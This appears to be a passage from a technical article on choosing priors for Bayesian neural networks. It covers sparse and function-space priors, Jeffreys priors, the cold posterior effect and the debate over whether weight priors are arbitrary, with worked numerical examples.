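Under a heavy-tailed prior, most weights are small and a few are very large. According to Arnstad, Rønneberg and Storvik (2026), in *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Fortuin and colleagues found in 2022 that ordinary training gives fully connected layers heavy-tailed weights, and recommended heavy-tailed priors for those layers. Arnstad and colleagues ask whether a prior should copy this tendency or counteract it. Trained weights reflect the optimiser as well as the task, so a prior that copies them also includes some of the optimiser's effects.

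Their own prior gives the weight from input $k$ to neuron $j$ the distribution

$$w_{jk} \sim \mathcal N\big(0,\; \tau^2 \lambda_j^2\, \xi_{jk}\big) .$$

Here $\tau$ is a scale for the whole layer, $\lambda_j$ is a scale for the neuron, and the $\xi_{jk}$ are fractions that divide the neuron's variance among its inputs. The fractions have a Dirichlet distribution with parameter $\alpha$. A small $\alpha$ gives most of the variance to a few inputs, and a large one shares it evenly. The scales have heavy-tailed distributions, with a soft cap on their size.

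In experiments on simulated and real data, the resulting networks predicted about as well as those with other sparse priors, used substantially fewer effective parameters and were easier to prune. The advantages were clearest with correlated inputs and moderately small data sets.

Whether a weight vector is sparse depends on the choice of axes. Rotating it from (1, 0) to (0.71, 0.71) leaves its density unchanged under a zero-mean Gaussian prior with equal variances, but the rotated vector has no zeros. A sparse prior on the first layer therefore favours different functions when the network's inputs are rotated combinations of the original measurements than when they are the measurements themselves. Such a prior makes sense when the analyst believes that each input is meaningful on its own, as with separate medical tests.

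Neal's scaling can also fail with heavy tails. If the outgoing weights in the first example have independent Cauchy distributions, whose tails are so heavy that they have no variance, the median size of the output at $x = 1$ is about $0.4M$, or 40 at width 100 and 4,000 at width 10,000. Multiplying the weights by $1/\sqrt{M}$ still gives different medians, 4 and 40. Only a factor of $1/M$ makes them equal.

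### Tuning the weights to match functions

People often know more about functions than about weights. They may expect a smooth curve that stays within certain limits and varies over a certain distance, and a Gaussian process can express all of this. In 2022 Tran and colleagues adjusted the prior over a network's weights until the functions it produced resembled draws from a chosen Gaussian process, then sampled the posterior as usual. Linhard and Filippone (2026), in *Sparsifying Stochasticity, Not Capacity*, report that this can improve performance substantially. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* also developed a network prior for simulation-based inference, and found less overconfidence than in similar methods without Bayesian neural networks.

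Matching two distributions over functions requires a measure of the distance between them, and in practice researchers compare them only at selected inputs. Linhard and Filippone use a distance that, in its simplest form, compares the means and second moments of the outputs at those inputs.

The first example shows how much the choice of matching inputs can matter. For positive $x$ the network computes a straight line through the origin, so $f(2) = 2f(1)$. Suppose the target process has variance 1 everywhere and a correlation of 0.61 between inputs 1 and 2. Matching at input 1 alone gives $f(1)$ a variance of 1 and $f(2)$ a variance of 4. Matching at both inputs gives them variances of 0.30 and 1.19. Neither choice matches the target's variance at both inputs, because $f(2)$ has four times the variance of $f(1)$ whatever the variances of the weights.

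Linhard and Filippone draw 70% of their comparison points from the training inputs and the rest uniformly from the input range. The uniform share determines how strongly the prior constrains the network away from the data, where people most want to know its uncertainty. Their tuning can also shrink some prior variances to zero, and training then learns a single value for each of those weights. On standard regression problems, networks with about half of their parameters treated this way matched fully Bayesian ones.

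### Priors placed directly on functions

In 2019, Sun and colleagues proposed a more direct approach that drops the weight prior and penalises the approximate posterior for differing from a Gaussian process over functions. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the process to the approximation. Burt and colleagues showed that this divergence is infinite, according to *Function-Space Priors for Bayesian Neural ODEs with Application to Vessel Trajectory Prediction* (Lee, Koo and Kim, 2026).

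The divergence is infinite whenever the approximation gives positive probability to an event that has probability zero under the prior. This happens with the straight line, because its values at inputs 1 and 2 always satisfy $f(2) = 2f(1)$, and a typical Gaussian process gives probability zero to any such exact relation. The outputs of a larger network satisfy more complicated relations, which appear once there are more inputs than weights.

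Rudner and colleagues keep the divergence finite by giving the prior and the approximation the same architecture, but their prior again comes from weights. Lee and colleagues instead keep a Gaussian weight prior and multiply it by a term that favours smoothness at a fixed set of points. Their network predicts ship movements near New York from irregular position reports, and they place the points where ships in the training data usually travelled, or near turns and changes of speed. They report better accuracy and calibration than with the weight prior alone.

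Their smoothness term depends only on the function, so the combined prior is invariant if the weight prior is converted properly, but the combined prior still depends on the chosen points. For the line $f(x) = s\,x$ with a standard normal prior on the slope and a target variance of 1, a single point at $x = 1$ reduces the slope's prior variance from 1 to 1/2, while a single point at $x = 2$ reduces it to 1/5. L-MAP, the penalty on changes in a network's outputs, requires a distribution of inputs for a similar reason.

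### Jeffreys priors for networks

The Jeffreys prior is tempting for a network because it can be used without any opinion about weights or functions. In *Priors for Neural Networks*, Herbert Lee derived it for regression networks with one hidden layer of logistic neurons, whose outputs rise smoothly from 0 to 1.

Lee first considers a flat prior and shows that the resulting posterior integrates to infinity. As a logistic neuron's incoming weights grow, its output approaches a step function and the fit stops changing, so the likelihood stays near a positive constant over an infinite range of weights. Lee therefore bounds the incoming weights and excludes settings where neurons nearly duplicate one another, arguing that the excluded functions are numerically indistinguishable from ones that remain.

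But the bound also affects probabilities. If a neuron's steepness is uniform between 0 and 100, it has a 5% probability of being below 5. Raising the upper limit to 1,000 reduces that probability to 0.5%. Unless the data rule out steps, the posterior odds of a smooth neuron also fall tenfold.

The Jeffreys prior also gives a posterior with an infinite total, so it needs a bound as well. It depends oddly on the network's size and weights. For a network with $r$ inputs and $k$ hidden neurons, its formula includes the noise precision (one over the noise variance) raised to the power $((r+2)k - 1)/2$. With one input and three neurons the power is 4, and each extra neuron adds 1.5, so the prior favours low noise more strongly in larger networks. The formula also includes each neuron's outgoing weight raised to the power $r+1$. With ten inputs, an outgoing weight of 2 has 2,048 times the prior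 density of an outgoing weight of 1, and the density is zero if any outgoing weight is zero.

Lee suggests a variant that computes separate Jeffreys priors for the incoming weights, the outgoing weights and the noise. This removes both powers, but the posterior still has an infinite total without a bound. When networks were fitted to a year of ozone levels, the flat prior and this variant gave curves that followed more of the ups and downs than the curve from weight decay. Lee chose the strength of weight decay only as an example, so the comparison shows how much the prior can change the curve, not which prior is best.

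The scaling symmetry of a ReLU network makes the determinant of the Fisher information zero everywhere. The determinant is also zero in any network with more weights than training outputs, if the information is computed from the training inputs alone. In both cases, the Jeffreys rule gives every weight setting a density of zero.

An analyst can discard the zero factors, or apply the rule to the combinations of weights that determine the function, such as the product $w_1 w_2$ in the two-weight network. A large network still has many directions that the data barely constrain, and Abbott and Machta found that the Jeffreys prior is badly biased in that situation.

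### Cold posteriors

Experiments by Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) suggested that something was wrong with the usual priors or with how people used them. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, they sampled the posterior of a residual network on CIFAR-10. Averaging the sampled networks' predictions gave worse results than a single network trained by gradient descent. The average improved greatly when they raised the posterior density to a power $1/T$ with a "temperature" $T$ below 1/10, and it was still better than the single network at $T = 10^{-4}$. For a network that classified film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

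Sampling at temperature $T = 0.1$ is equivalent to counting every training example ten times and dividing the variance of a Gaussian prior by ten. Neither is justified in a correct Bayesian analysis. Wenzel and colleagues found that many earlier papers had used low temperatures, one of them because of a programming mistake. Their checks suggested that the sampler was accurate, and $T = 1$ worked best on artificial data drawn from the prior, so they suspected that the problem was the prior or the likelihood.

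Raising the whole posterior density to a power is not reparametrisation-invariant, because it also raises the Jacobian factor to that power. Some researchers cool only the likelihood, an operation that is invariant. For the coin that landed heads three times and tails once, with a prior flat in $p$, the predicted chance of heads is as follows.

| Working in | $T = 1$ | $T = 0.1$, whole density cooled | $T = 0.1$, likelihood cooled |
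|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ | 0.667 | 0.738 | 0.738 |
| Log-odds | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.738 |
| Odds | 0.667 | 0.517 | 0.738 |

As $T$ approaches zero, the middle column approaches the MAP estimate in each parametrisation. With a Gaussian prior on the weights, the two kinds of cooling differ only in the width of the prior, so changing the prior variance turns one into the other.

One explanation, from Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020) in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, is that common priors greatly overestimate label noise in collections such as CIFAR-10, where nearly all labels are correct. Suppose a photograph is labelled "cat", and one network gave "cat" 99% while another gave it 60%. The label favours the first network by a factor of 1.65 at $T = 1$ and about 150 at $T = 0.1$. The larger factor fits the belief that ten annotators would all say "cat". Adlam and colleagues prove that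 for Gaussian-process regression, the posterior at any temperature is an ordinary posterior under some other prior. They have no such result for classification.

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), Izmailov and colleagues used much more computation, running Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on modern architectures with the entire training set at every step. At $T = 1$ the model averages clearly beat standard training, and cooling was unnecessary and sometimes harmful. They concluded that the cold-posterior effect came largely from data augmentation, which means training on shifted or mirrored copies of each image. These copies are not independent observations, and the ordinary likelihood does not specify how much each should count.

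The cause of the cold posterior effect is still unsettled. According to Arnstad and colleagues, Fortuin and colleagues found that the effect can persist without data augmentation, depending on the architecture. In 2024, Marek and colleagues attributed it to a misspecified model that underfits or overstates label noise. These accounts are compatible because a temperature can compensate for several errors at once, so we can't tell from a good score at a low temperature which part of the model needs to be fixed.

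The 2021 study also found that predictions changed little with the prior's variance, but that the Bayesian averages did surprisingly badly on inputs unlike the training data. Prior conformity may explain this. If 100 pixels are always dark in training, the data don't constrain their weights, which keep their prior distribution. When noise lights up those pixels, weights with unit variance add a random amount with a standard deviation of 10 to a neuron's input. A single network trained with weight decay would be unaffected, because weight decay would have set those weights to zero.

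### Is the function prior arbitrary?

In a blog post from around the start of 2020, Gelada and Buckman argued that there is no good reason for the priors used in Bayesian neural networks. Suppose one network has learned the training examples correctly, while another fits the same examples plus some with corrupted labels, and so gives wrong answers elsewhere. Both have likelihood 1 on the clean examples. If the prior gives them similar probabilities, so does the posterior, and no amount of clean data can separate them. Gelada and Buckman call such a prior *generalisation-agnostic*.

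They suspected that Gaussian weight priors are like this. A Gaussian density changes smoothly, and training moves the weights only slightly from their random starting values whether the labels are clean or corrupted, so the good and bad networks should have similar prior densities. They called this step speculation, and it confuses density with measure. Two weight settings can have the same density even when vastly more settings produce one's function than the other's, as happened with "always 0" for the single neuron.

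Wilson (2019), in *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning*, had already made the main reply, that the prior over functions is what matters. A vague prior directly over functions would amount to white noise, but a vague prior over the weights of a structured architecture gives a structured prior over functions. Wilson adds that when the prior over weights is vague, the likelihood alone determines how much each setting of the weights counts, so the average takes place in function space and is invariant to reparametrisation. This is correct once the measure over weights is fixed. Choosing a new vague prior after changing the architecture or the parametrisation gives a different average, as it did for the lines with one, two and three weights.

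Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, drew random networks with a small convolutional architecture and measured the correlation between their outputs for pairs of handwritten digits. Pairs from the same class were more correlated than pairs from different classes at every prior variance they tried. Wilson and Izmailov also cite an earlier result in which passing CIFAR-10 images through an untrained convolutional network raised a simple classifier's accuracy from 54% to 71%.

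Their most relevant test uses the marginal likelihood, and Bayes' theorem shows why. After training data $D$, the odds that a model gives to right rather than wrong labels on new inputs are

$$\frac{P(\text{right labels} \mid D)}{P(\text{wrong labels} \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \text{ and right labels})}{P(D \text{ and wrong labels})} .$$

Wilson and Izmailov found that the marginal likelihood fell as they corrupted more of the CIFAR-10 labels, both for a Gaussian process and for a residual network. If the prior were agnostic between true and corrupted labels, the marginal likelihood would have stayed about the same. The Gaussian process could fit completely random labels perfectly, but its accuracy on new images was then 10.4%, compared with 54.3% when it was trained on the true labels. A model can thus be flexible enough to memorise noise while its prior gives noise a low probability.

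The size of the fall is uncertain because the network's marginal likelihood was estimated with a Laplace approximation, which depends on the parametrisation. The direction of the change is more convincing because the Gaussian process also showed a fall, using a different approximation.

The evidence seems enough to reject the claim that these priors are agnostic on images. It doesn't meet Gelada and Buckman's broader demand that anyone who offers uncertainty estimates should show that the prior behind them is good. Favouring the right labels to some degree is much weaker than assigning them the right probability. Wilson and Izmailov regard every such model as misspecified and expect a temperature other than 1 to work best. This is sensible for prediction, but the temperature is then chosen using held-out data, and the prior alone no longer represents anyone's beliefs.

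The two sides also disagreed about ensembles, which average the predictions of networks trained from different random starts. Gelada and Buckman cite the consistently better results of ensembles as evidence against Bayesian networks, while Wilson and Izmailov consider an ensemble an approximate Bayesian average. In a small regression problem, 50 independently trained networks came closer to the results of a long reference sampling run than a common Gaussian approximation did.

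### Checking a prior before using it

Wilson describes how to inspect a function prior by repeatedly drawing weights from their prior and computing the resulting function. The outputs' typical size, smoothness and confidence on inputs outside the training data are easier to judge than a weight's variance. When Wilson and Izmailov did this on CIFAR-10 with a very broad prior, each random network favoured one class across the whole test set, which is an implausible belief about photographs.

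The next step is to change the parameters, width or input units and check whether the predictions change. If the analyst rewrites the network in new parameters and converts the prior with its Jacobian factor, the exact predictions cannot change, so any change comes from approximation error or a mistake in the code. If the analyst instead applies the same recipe for the prior, such as "standard normal weights", in the new parameters or at a new width, the change measures how much the predictions depend on the recipe. Input units can matter too. In the network at the start, recording pixel brightness from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1 raises the output's prior standard deviation from 0.71 to 180, even with Neal's scaling.

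Suppose we train that network on one observation, an output of 1 at $x = 1$ with noise of variance 1. The Gaussian approximation gives these predictions:

| Variance of outgoing weights | Width | Prediction at $x = 1$ | Standard deviation at $x = 1$ | Standard deviation at $x = -1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 7.1 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 71 |
| 1/width | 100 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
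| 1/width | 10,000 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

In the first two rows, width has almost no effect at the observed input. Its effect appears at $x = -1$, where there are no data and the uncertainty grows tenfold. The check therefore has to include inputs far from the training examples.

The agreement between the last two rows does not make 0.33 the right prediction, because doubling the standard deviation of the outgoing weights at both widths gives 0.67 at both. A hundred observations at $x = 1$ that average 1 would bring the two predictions to 0.980 and 0.995. At $x = -1$, however many observations arrived at positive inputs, the standard deviation would stay at 0.71 under the original prior and 1.41 under the doubled one. The analyst can choose between those two numbers only from what they know about the size of such outputs.
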